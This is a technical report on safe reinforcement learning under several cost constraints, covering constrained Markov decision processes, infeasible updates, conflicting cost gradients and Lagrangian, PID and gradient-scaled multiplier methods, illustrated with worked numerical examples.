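# Safe reinforcement learning with several constraints at once: infeasible limits and conflicting gradients

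## What changes when a learning agent has several safety limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds separate signals, called costs, that measure unwanted behaviour, and training searches for the highest reward that keeps every cost under its limit. When there is only one cost, the main difficulty is how much reward to give up for safety. Several costs can also conflict with each other, so that the obvious way to reduce one increases another.

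A legged robot is a typical case. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) trained simulated two- and four-legged robots to follow velocity commands under three constraints, each with its own cost and limit. The robots had to keep the body upright, hold the centre of mass above a minimum height and put their feet down at prescribed moments. An untrained robot may well fail all three. A wide, low crouch might steady the body, but it lowers the centre of mass, and standing taller might make the robot lose its balance.

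A limit on each cost is easier to choose than a fixed weight for subtracting that cost from the reward, because a limit specifies directly how much of the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested fixed weights with one cost, on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe region. Robots trained with a weight of 1 pursued the reward and incurred very high costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. A usable weight lies somewhere between the two, but the designer has to find it by repeated training, and with several costs the designer has to find several weights at once.

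### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. A CMDP has states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities between states, a distribution of starting states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. It also has $K$ cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_K$ and $K$ limits $d_1,\dots,d_K$.

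A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice it is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The expected return of a policy is its average discounted total of reward, and each cost has an expected total of the same form:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad J_{C_k}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C_k(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

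The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k\;\text{ for }k=1,\dots,K.$$

A policy that meets every limit is feasible. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 1 at every time step adds up to a discounted total of 100, so the limit of 2.5 that Kim and colleagues set for tilting allows the robot to lean too far in roughly one step out of forty. Because the limits apply to averages, a feasible policy can still exceed them in some episodes.

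Training finds better policies by using the advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average choice in that state. Each cost has its own advantage $A^{\pi}_{C_k}$, and a positive value means the action leads to a higher expected cost than the policy's average choice.

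The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space along which the expected return rises fastest:

$$g=\nabla_{\theta}J(\pi_\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that the policy visits. A step along $g$ makes actions with positive advantage more likely. Replacing $A^{\pi}$ with $A^{\pi}_{C_k}$ gives the gradient of cost $k$, written $b_k$ below. A small change of parameters $x$ then changes the return by about $g^{\top}x$ and cost $k$ by about $b_k^{\top}x$.

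A changed policy visits different states, which data from the old policy do not cover. Trust-region methods therefore replace the true return and costs with surrogates, estimates that use only samples from the old policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the surrogate for the return matches the true return in value and gradient at the old policy. The surrogate can become inaccurate as the policy moves further away, and the gradient alone is not enough to determine how far it can move before that happens.

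Trust regions answer that question by limiting how much the policy's behaviour may change in one update. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over actions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{a}p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they part. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal odds and training shifts the odds to 55 against 45, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is about 0.005. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, average this quantity over the states the old policy visits and require the average to stay below a small number $\delta$. The policies that pass this test form the trust region:

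$$\big\{\theta:\;\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta})\le\delta\big\}.$$

For small steps the average divergence is close to $\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx$, where $H$ is the divergence's matrix of second derivatives at the current policy, also known as the Fisher information matrix. (Achiam and colleagues put the new policy first in the divergence, which makes no difference to this second-order approximation.) The matrix is needed because a tiny change in one network weight can alter the behaviour far more than a large change in another.

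*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) derives the natural gradient from this approximation. Maximise $g^{\top}x$ subject to $\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$. At the optimum $Hx$ must point along $g$, so $x$ is a multiple of $H^{-1}g$, the natural gradient, and the edge of the trust region fixes the multiple:

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

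If $H$ is the identity matrix, this is an ordinary gradient step of length $\sqrt{2\delta}$. For large networks, implementations avoid inverting $H$ by approximating $H^{-1}g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $H$ with vectors. They then shorten the step by a backtracking line search until the trust-region condition holds, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Fixing the size of the behavioural change helped in experiments by Schulman and colleagues. A natural-gradient method with a fixed step-size parameter did well on the two easier tasks but never got a simulated hopper or walker to move forward, while the version that enforced the KL limit at each update solved all the tasks.

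Adding the costs to this local problem gives the form in which Achiam and colleagues solve it. Let $c_k=J_{C_k}(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}})-d_k$ be the amount by which cost $k$ currently exceeds its limit (negative if there is room left). The update solves

$$\max_{x}\;g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_k+b_k^{\top}x\le0\;\text{ for all }k,\qquad\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

Everything hangs on whether any $x$ satisfies these conditions together.

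### What "infeasible" can mean

The word "infeasible" is used loosely in this field. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the terminology in existing work on safe reinforcement learning as varying and often inconsistent. Its constraints must hold at every time step, not just in the expected total as in a CMDP, but one of its distinctions applies to both settings. A state is infeasible if no policy can satisfy the constraints from there, whereas a policy is infeasible in a state if that policy does not satisfy them from there. In the paper's emergency-braking example, a vehicle whose policy had been trained for 50 steps drove into a situation where it could no longer satisfy its constraint. After 10,000 training steps, the vehicle stayed within the constraint throughout, which shows that the task was solvable and that the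 earlier failure was due to the half-trained policy.

With limits on expected totals, the worst case is that they are jointly infeasible, meaning that no policy meets all of them, though each may be attainable by itself. For example, a delivery robot might have no gait that meets both a minimum average speed and a cap on energy use. More training cannot help, so someone has to relax a limit or decide which one the agent may violate.

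An infeasible update is probably much more common. Here a feasible policy exists, but it lies outside the trust region, so no permitted step reaches it. Kim and colleagues call this the "infeasible starting case", since a randomly initialised policy can easily begin far from every feasible one. It can also happen later. Achiam and colleagues point out that approximation errors sometimes lead to a bad step, after which the local problem may have no solution. The natural response is a recovery step, an update that ignores the reward and only reduces violations. The direction of that step is obvious with one cost but not with several, and much of the difference between methods is in how they choose it.

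The remaining failure comes from approximation. Algorithms use linear approximations of the costs, and the linearised constraints can be impossible to satisfy together even when some policies meet every limit. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, currently 0, and two costs exceed their limits by $0.05+\theta-\theta^2$ and $0.05-\theta$. Their slopes at $\theta=0$ are $1$ and $-1$, so the linearised constraints require a step $x$ in $\theta$ with both $x\le-0.05$ and $x\ge0.05$. Yet at $\theta=2$ both costs are 1.95 below their limits. The linearisation misses this because the first cost rises initially and then falls steeply, while its slope at 0 reflects only the rise. Enlarging the trust region would not help, because no step of any length satisfies both linearised constraints.

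The linearised test can also be too optimistic. Suppose a single cost $1+\theta^2$ has a limit of 0.5, and the agent is at $\theta=1$. The excess is 1.5 and the slope is 2, so the step $x=-0.75$ satisfies the linearised constraint $1.5+2x\le0$. But the true cost never drops below 1, so no value of $\theta$ meets the limit. Finding a solution to the local problem therefore doesn't prove that the limits are attainable, and failing to find one may mean that the limits are impossible, the step is too short or the linearisation is misleading.

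Slater's condition is the usual assumption for keeping some of this at bay. It requires a policy that meets every limit with room to spare:

$$\text{there is a policy }\hat\pi\text{ with }J_{C_k}(\hat\pi)<d_k\text{ for all }k.$$

If Slater's condition holds, the limits are jointly feasible by definition. Updates can still be infeasible, because $\hat\pi$ may be any distance from the current policy. The linearised constraints can also be inconsistent, as they are in the one-parameter example even though $\theta=2$ comfortably satisfies Slater's condition.

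One extra assumption closes that last gap. If the costs are convex functions of the parameters, each of them lies on or above its own tangent, and so

$$J_{C_k}(\theta_{\text{old}})+b_k^{\top}(\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})\;\le\;J_{C_k}(\hat\theta)\;<\;d_k .$$

The step $\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}$ therefore satisfies every linearised constraint, though it may be far too long for the trust region. Kim and colleagues use this argument to show that their own recovery problem always has a solution. The argument assumes convexity, which is not guaranteed when the policy is a neural network.

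Papers differ in what they mean by Slater's condition. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the name for the weaker assumption that some policy satisfies $J_{C_k}\le d_k$, with equality allowed, and say that it keeps the Lagrange multipliers bounded. (A Lagrange multiplier is a non-negative weight on a cost, which training raises while the limit is exceeded and lowers while it is met.) In general, guaranteeing a bound requires the strict inequality $J_{C_k}<d_k$. For example, suppose the problem is to maximise $\theta$ subject to $\theta^2\le0$. Only $\theta=0$ is feasible, and it has no slack. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the quantity to maximise becomes $\theta-\lambda\theta^2$, which peaks at $\theta=1/(2\lambda)$. This is above zero for every positive $\lambda$, so the limit is always exceeded and training keeps raising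 $\lambda$ without bound.

### When two gradients conflict

A small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient of cost $i$ changes cost $j$ by about $-\alpha\,b_i^{\top}b_j$. If the inner product $b_i^{\top}b_j$ is negative, the change is positive, and repairing one cost raises the other. The two gradients then conflict. Dividing by their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{b_i^{\top}b_j}{\lVert b_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert},$$

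which does not depend on the units in which the costs are measured. Yao and colleagues define conflict with a threshold on this cosine, so that only pairs below some negative value count, and use a second threshold at the high end for redundant constraints, whose gradients point in nearly the same direction. Their illustration is a car. At the moment they depict, keeping to the lane and avoiding a collision call for much the same correction, while keeping to the lane and staying above a minimum speed call for opposite ones. A few seconds of driving or a few updates of the policy could change that. Conflict belongs to a pair of costs at a given policy, and the same pair may be harmless elsewhere.

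The sign is reversed for the reward, because training increases the reward and reduces the costs. Reward and cost $k$ conflict when $g^{\top}b_k$ is positive, since a small step along $g$ then increases both.

There is a complication that the plain cosine hides. A trust-region method steps along $-H^{-1}b_i$ and not along $-b_i$, and the effect on cost $j$ is then proportional to $-b_j^{\top}H^{-1}b_i$. This can have the opposite sign. Take the gradients $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(-0.6,0.8)$, whose inner product is $-0.6$, and suppose

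$$H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $b_2^{\top}H^{-1}b_1=-0.6+0.64=0.04$. The two costs conflict under ordinary gradient steps, but a natural gradient step that lowers one also lowers the other very slightly. A method that measures conflict with one kind of gradient and takes steps with the other can misjudge whether two costs conflict.

### When every violated cost can fall at once

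Two costs conflict when the direction that lowers one fastest raises the other, but some other direction may lower both. A common descent direction is a change $x$ with $b_k^{\top}x<0$ for every violated cost $k$. The matrix $H$ does not appear in this condition, so whether such a direction exists does not depend on how the method measures its steps.

A common descent direction for the violated costs exists exactly when the convex hull of their gradients $b_k$ does not contain zero. This follows from Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result on linear inequalities. The hull is the set of all weighted averages $\sum_k w_kb_k$ with non-negative weights that sum to one. It is a line segment for two gradients and normally a triangle for three.

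Half of the proof takes one line. If some average is zero, then for any $x$

$$0=\Big(\sum_k w_kb_k\Big)^{\top}x=\sum_k w_k\,(b_k^{\top}x),$$

and this is impossible if every $b_k^{\top}x$ is negative.

The other half is more useful, because it produces the direction. Suppose the hull does not contain zero, and let $p$ be the point of the hull closest to zero. Take any gradient $b_k$ and walk from $p$ a small fraction $t$ of the way towards it. The hull is convex, so the walk stays inside it and cannot end up closer to zero than $p$:

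$$\lVert p+t(b_k-p)\rVert^2=\lVert p\rVert^2+2t\,p^{\top}(b_k-p)+t^2\lVert b_k-p\rVert^2\;\ge\;\lVert p\rVert^2 .$$

For very small $t$ this forces $p^{\top}(b_k-p)\ge0$, which means $p^{\top}b_k\ge\lVert p\rVert^2>0$. The direction $x=-p$ therefore lowers every violated cost. Finding $p$ is a small quadratic program because it has only one unknown weight per cost, however many parameters the policy has.

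With two costs, the condition almost never fails. It fails only if zero lies on the segment between $b_1$ and $b_2$, which means that one of them is zero or that $b_1$ is a negative multiple of $b_2$. A zero gradient can occur, for instance when a robot falls over in every episode and no small change of its parameters makes any difference. Exactly opposite gradients are very unlikely in a space of thousands of dimensions. In all other cases, some small change of the parameters lowers both costs, even if their gradients conflict.

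Three costs can fail without any opposed pair. Let the gradients be

$$b_1=(1,0),\qquad b_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad b_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),$$

which point 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a common descent direction. But the three add up to zero, so their plain average is zero and no direction lowers all three. The best compromise between the first two, $-(b_1+b_2)$, is exactly $b_3$, the direction in which the third cost rises fastest. Checking the costs pair by pair would not reveal the problem.

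Exact cancellation like this would also be a coincidence in a large network, because a handful of gradients in thousands of dimensions will usually be linearly independent. When they are, no weighted average of them is zero, and a step can be chosen to change each cost by any desired amount. But that step may have to be long. If each of the three gradients above is given a third component of 0.01, the direction $(0,0,-1)$ lowers all three costs, but at a rate of only 0.01. Removing an excess of 0.05 from each then takes a step of length 5, compared with about 0.05 for correcting any one cost along its own gradient.

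For two costs with gradients of length one and the same excess $e$, the shortest step that repairs both, with $H$ the identity, has length

$$e\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\cos\varphi}} .$$

With $e=0.05$, the joint repair step has length 0.071 when the gradients are at right angles and 0.71 when their cosine is $-0.99$. Conflicting gradients make the joint repair longer but rarely impossible. The length matters because trust regions rule out long steps.

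If every cost is over its limit, a common descent direction exists exactly when the linearised constraints have a common solution, because a long enough step in that direction removes every excess. If some costs are still within their limits, a step that long may push them over. For example, let $x$ be the change in a single parameter. A violated cost with slope 1 and excess 0.05 requires $x\le-0.05$, while a satisfied cost with slope $-1$ and 0.01 of room requires $x\ge-0.01$. The violated cost can fall a little without breaking the other limit, but the linearised constraints have no common solution.

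### A numerical example for comparing methods

The example that runs through the rest of the report has two parameters, an identity matrix for $H$, and costs and reward that are exactly linear, so that nothing depends on approximation error. One update may move the parameters by a length of at most 0.1, which corresponds to $\delta=0.005$. The gradients all have length one:

$$b_1=(1,0),\qquad b_2=(-0.6,0.8),\qquad g=(0.8,0.6).$$

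Both costs exceed their limits by 0.05. The cosine between the cost gradients is $-0.6$, so the costs conflict. The reward conflicts with the first cost ($g^{\top}b_1=0.8$) and is neutral towards the second ($g^{\top}b_2=0$). Some simple steps have these effects:

| Step | Change of parameters | Length | Cost 1 over limit | Cost 2 over limit | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
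| Climb the reward | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| Repair cost 1 only | (-0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 | -0.04 |
| Repair cost 2 only | (0.03, -0.04) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair both | (-0.05, -0.10) | 0.112 | 0 | 0 | -0.10 |

Repairing either violation alone takes a step of length 0.05, half the maximum of 0.1 that the trust region allows. To repair both, the step must satisfy two conditions. The first limit requires $x_1\le-0.05$. The second requires $-0.6x_1+0.8x_2\le-0.05$, which means $x_2\le-0.10$ when $x_1=-0.05$. The shortest step that satisfies both is $(-0.05,-0.10)$, whose length of 0.112 is slightly more than the trust region allows.

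The update is therefore infeasible even though the problem is feasible. Two permitted steps in the right direction reach a feasible policy, and a change of $(-0.10,-0.20)$ would leave both costs 0.05 below their limits, so Slater's condition also holds. The difficulty comes entirely from the angle between the two cost gradients. By the formula above, if the cosine of that angle were $-0.5$ or higher, one permitted step would have brought both costs within their limits from the same excesses.

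## One multiplier per cost: Lagrangian methods

A trust-region update looks for a single step that satisfies every linearised constraint. Lagrangian methods avoid that problem. They give each cost its own multiplier and subtract the weighted excesses from the return:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big),\qquad\lambda_k\ge0 .$$

If a policy exceeds any limit, a large enough multiplier makes $\mathcal{L}$ as low as one likes. If the policy is feasible, the lowest value is $J(\pi)$ itself, with all multipliers at zero. Maximising over policies the minimum over multipliers is therefore the same as solving the original constrained problem. In practice, training alternates between a gradient step for the policy and one for the multipliers:

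$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\Big(g-\sum_k\lambda_kb_k\Big),\qquad \lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\,(J_{C_k}(\pi_\theta)-d_k)\big).$$

The policy stops moving when $g=\sum_k\lambda_kb_k$. In the numerical example, the best feasible policy is at $(-0.05,-0.10)$, where both costs are exactly at their limits. Solving $(0.8,0.6)=\lambda_1(1,0)+\lambda_2(-0.6,0.8)$ gives $\lambda_1=1.25$ and $\lambda_2=0.75$, and with these multipliers the policy stays there.

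With both multipliers at 1, the policy moves in the direction $(0.4,-0.2)$ instead. Per unit of step size, this raises cost 1 by 0.4 and lowers cost 2 by 0.4. Cost 1 falls only if $\lambda_1>0.8+0.6\lambda_2$, and cost 2 falls only if $\lambda_2>0.6\lambda_1$. Putting more weight on one cost therefore increases the weight needed to lower the other.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, an early deep-learning form of this scheme for a single constraint. At each time step, RCPO replaces the reward $r$ with $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the step's cost. It then trains an actor-critic learner, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how well the policy will do from each state. The critic learns fastest and the multiplier slowest, so the policy has largely adapted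 to the current penalty before the penalty changes. RCPO extends easily to several costs, since one critic can learn from $r-\sum_k\lambda_kc_k$.

By its convergence theorem, RCPO almost surely reaches a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted penalty meets the limit. This assumption rules out policies that exceed the limit but whose penalty no small change can reduce. It is much harder to justify with several costs, because there may be no policy that meets all the limits together even if every local minimum of each cost meets that cost's own limit.

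Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. The final averages ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three of the six were slightly over the limit. The same fixed penalty could be too weak for one robot and too strong for another. With a weight of 0.1, the swimming robot averaged 32.8% torque, while the two-legged "half-cheetah" averaged 13.9% but earned a reward of about zero. With RCPO, the half-cheetah earned a reward of 1,547 but averaged 26.7% torque.

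### What a zero duality gap guarantees

For fixed multipliers, let $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$. $D(\lambda)$ is at least the best feasible return, because the penalty terms cannot lower a feasible policy's score. The dual problem is to minimize $D(\lambda)$ over the multipliers, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible return. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs. The dual problem is convex and has only $K$ unknowns, however large the policy.

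*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a CMDP is not a convex problem in the policy. But a policy can also be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The return and all the costs are linear in these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a convex set. With finitely many states and actions, the CMDP is then a linear program, so it has no duality gap if it is feasible and has a finite optimum.

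The theorem assumes Slater's condition, as a NeurIPS reviewer noted. It holds exactly for a general class of policies, but only approximately for sufficiently rich parametrisations such as large neural networks. It also requires the environment's transition probabilities to be fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these probabilities are known only to lie within a range and the policy is judged by the worst case. The duality gap is then positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

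Computing $D(\lambda)$ also requires finding the best policy for the penalised reward, which is a full reinforcement learning problem for every choice of multipliers. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Paternain and colleagues say that if you can solve unconstrained problems well, you can also solve constrained ones. That condition is doubtful with neural networks. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) object that existing theory only guarantees reaching a point where the policy gradient is zero, and that alternating gradient steps can be unstable on a problem of this form.

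Even if every policy update were perfect, the last policy of a training run could still be infeasible. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an action with reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best feasible policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of the first action, then

$$\mathcal{L}=p-\lambda(p-0.5)=p(1-\lambda)+0.5\lambda .$$

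The best response is $p=1$ when $\lambda<1$, which breaks the limit, and $p=0$ when $\lambda>1$, which earns nothing. The dual optimum is at $\lambda=1$ with value 0.5, so the duality gap is zero, but every $p$ scores the same there, so maximizing the Lagrangian does not select $p=0.5$. Training with exact best responses ends up alternating between $p=1$ and $p=0$. These policies average to the correct $p=0.5$, but each one either breaks the limit or earns nothing.

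Theoretical algorithms therefore return the average. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) uses a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it. Deep reinforcement learning normally keeps only the last network, which the mixture's guarantee does not cover.

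### How the work grows with the number of costs

Buckley and colleagues also calculated how much data their method needs. They assume a finite number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and actions $|\mathcal{A}|$, and a simulator that can sample what happens after any action in any state. The returned policy has to come within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible return. If it may also exceed each limit by up to $\epsilon$, the number of samples is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

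$$\frac{K\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2},\qquad\text{and if it may not exceed them at all,}\qquad\frac{K^3\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which one policy can meet every limit at once. Going from two costs to four doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by eight. The number of multiplier updates grows with $K^2$ in the first case and $K^4$ in the second, so it rises by a factor of 4 or 16.

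These are upper bounds, and the cube is probably an artefact of the proof, which restricts the multipliers to a grid with exponentially many points in $K$. Buckley and colleagues note that an earlier method has a strict bound that grows only linearly with the number of constraints, though that bound worsens faster as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The bounds have no term for conflicting gradients, because each iteration solves for the best policy outright instead of taking gradient steps in the policy. Conflict between the costs affects the bounds only through the joint margin $\zeta$. If lowering one cost tends to raise another, $\zeta$ may be small even when each limit is easy to meet by itself, and halving $\zeta$ quadruples the strict bound.

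### Delay and oscillation

A multiplier is essentially a running total of how far the cost has exceeded its limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back under that limit.

In the numerical example with two costs, both multipliers start at zero, and the policy and the multipliers use a step size of 0.01. The policy first increases reward, and cost 1 rises from 0.05 over its limit to 0.85 over after about 170 updates. By then its multiplier is large enough to reduce it, but reducing cost 1 raises cost 2, which peaks at about 0.80 over its limit after some 330 updates. After about 500 updates both costs are back within their limits, but both multipliers have reached about 2, well above the 1.25 and 0.75 at which the policy would settle. Training therefore keeps lowering the costs and sacrificing reward until the multipliers fall, and then the cycle repeats.

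The cycle gets longer when the cost gradients conflict. For two costs whose gradients have length one and are separated by an angle $\varphi$, the sum of the multipliers oscillates with a period proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\cos\varphi}$. At these step sizes, a cycle takes about 630 updates when the gradients are at right angles, 990 when the cosine is $-0.6$, and 6,300 when it is $-0.99$.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the problem as one of control engineering. The usual multiplier update is integral control, which reacts to the accumulated error. They add a proportional term, which reacts to the present error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its change. Writing $e_k$ for the current excess of cost $k$, the basic form is

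$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{\text{past}}e_k+K_D\,\Delta e_k\Big).$$

The proportional term drops as soon as the excess does, which damps the oscillation. The derivative term raises the penalty while a cost is still rising. In the numerical example, a small proportional term damps the oscillation, but the component in which both costs rise and fall together decays at only a quarter of the rate of the component in which they move in opposite directions.

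Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID multipliers and ordinary ones, even after extensive tuning. On a task of driving a simulated car to a goal, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

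In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared PID and ordinary multipliers on nine tasks. The underlying learner was PPO, a popular algorithm that discourages large policy changes. The PID version got back under the cost limit faster in seven tasks, but on one navigation task it earned a return of 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary multiplier. PID control seems to shorten violations fairly often, but it can greatly reduce reward.

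### Costs with large gradients

The units of a cost are arbitrary, but they affect the policy update. Suppose we measure cost 2 in the numerical example in units one tenth the size. Its gradient becomes $(-6,8)$ and its excess becomes 0.5, but the underlying problem stays the same. With both multipliers at 1, the update direction changes from $(0.4,-0.2)$ to $(5.8,-7.4)$, which is almost exactly the direction that lowers cost 2 fastest. An update with step size 0.01 now raises cost 1 from 0.05 to 0.108 over its limit.

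In principle the multipliers can correct for this, since the right value of $\lambda_2$ is now 0.075 instead of 0.75. But the excess is also ten times as large, so $\lambda_2$ grows ten times as fast towards a target a tenth the size. A step size that suits cost 1 may be far too large for cost 2. Stooke and colleagues include a way to make the method independent of the relative scale of reward and cost, but when there are several costs, their scales relative to each other matter too.

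CSPO, or constraint-sensitive policy optimization, takes the size of the gradient into account directly. The shortest step that removes an excess $c$, according to the linear approximation, is

$$x=-\frac{c}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b .$$

CSPO adds a fraction $\alpha$ of this correction to the policy update whenever the cost is over its limit. The effect is to replace the multiplier $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,c)}{\lVert b\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

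where $\epsilon$ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. A steep cost gets a smaller addition and a flat one a larger addition. Measuring a cost in different units leaves the resulting correction to the policy unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, though the ordinary part of the multiplier still depends on the units.

For several costs, Belouadah and colleagues propose adding a separate correction for each. They did not test this, as all nine of their experiments had a single cost limit, and they list multiple constraints as future work. The numerical example suggests that the corrections can conflict. With $\alpha=1$ and a policy step size of 1, they are the two single-cost repairs from the earlier table, $(-0.05,0)$ and $(0.03,-0.04)$. Their sum, $(-0.02,-0.04)$, lowers each cost by only 0.02. If cost 2 were 0.02 over its limit, the combined correction would raise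 cost 2 by 0.01. Scaling by gradient size keeps one cost from dominating another but does not remove this conflict.

On all nine tasks with one cost, CSPO recovered from violations faster than PPO with an ordinary multiplier. On the simulated hopper, it took 2.3 rounds of training on average, compared with 20.7 for PPO. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the gradient scaling, because APPO, an earlier method with a quadratic penalty but no such scaling, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five locomotion tasks.

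### When one cost makes up for another

The Lagrangian penalizes only the weighted sum of the excesses, so a large improvement in one cost can offset a violation of another. In the numerical example with both multipliers at 1, the step $(0.4,-0.2)$ raises one cost as much as it lowers the other, so the total penalty stays the same while the reward goes up.

*Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-constraint compensation and constructs a case in which even large multipliers don't prevent it. The paper's setting is simpler than a CMDP because in each round the agent knows the reward and costs of every action before it chooses, and its choice doesn't affect later options.

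If both multipliers are 20, a safe action that earns a reward of 1 and leaves both costs 0.1 below their limits has a Lagrangian score of $1+2+2=5$. Another action also earns 1, but exceeds the first limit by 0.3 and stays 1 below the second. It scores $1-6+20=15$, so the algorithm chooses it. Doubling both multipliers widens the unsafe action's lead from 10 to 20.

The compensation ends only when the multipliers move apart. If the same two actions are available in every round and the multipliers have a step size of 0.1, the algorithm breaks the first limit for about 100 rounds before it switches to the safe action. By then the first multiplier has risen to about 23 and the second has fallen to about 10.

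With budget limits alone, the problem does not arise in this form, because doing nothing uses no budget and leaves room under every limit. Under other constraints, there may be no such action. Even so, Chiefari and colleagues proved that their gradient updates keep the sum of $M$ multipliers below $14M/\zeta$ with high probability, where $\zeta$ is again the joint margin. The cumulative violation over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average violation per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee allows long stretches of violation, and its proof does not cover problems in which actions change future states.

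### Small margins and impossible limits

The joint margin also determines how large the multipliers need to be in a CMDP. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that meets every limit with at least $\zeta$ to spare, and $J^*$ the best feasible return. If the duality gap is zero, no policy can score above $J^*$ at the optimal multipliers $\lambda^*$, and so

$$J^*\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}(\hat\pi,\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J(\hat\pi)+\zeta\sum_k\lambda_k^*,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\sum_k\lambda_k^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\hat\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

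In the numerical example, the change $(-0.10,-0.20)$ leaves a margin of 0.05 on both costs and earns 0.10 less than the best feasible policy. The bound is therefore $0.10/0.05=2$, which equals $1.25+0.75$. The bound grows as the margin shrinks, and no bound exists if the limits are jointly infeasible.

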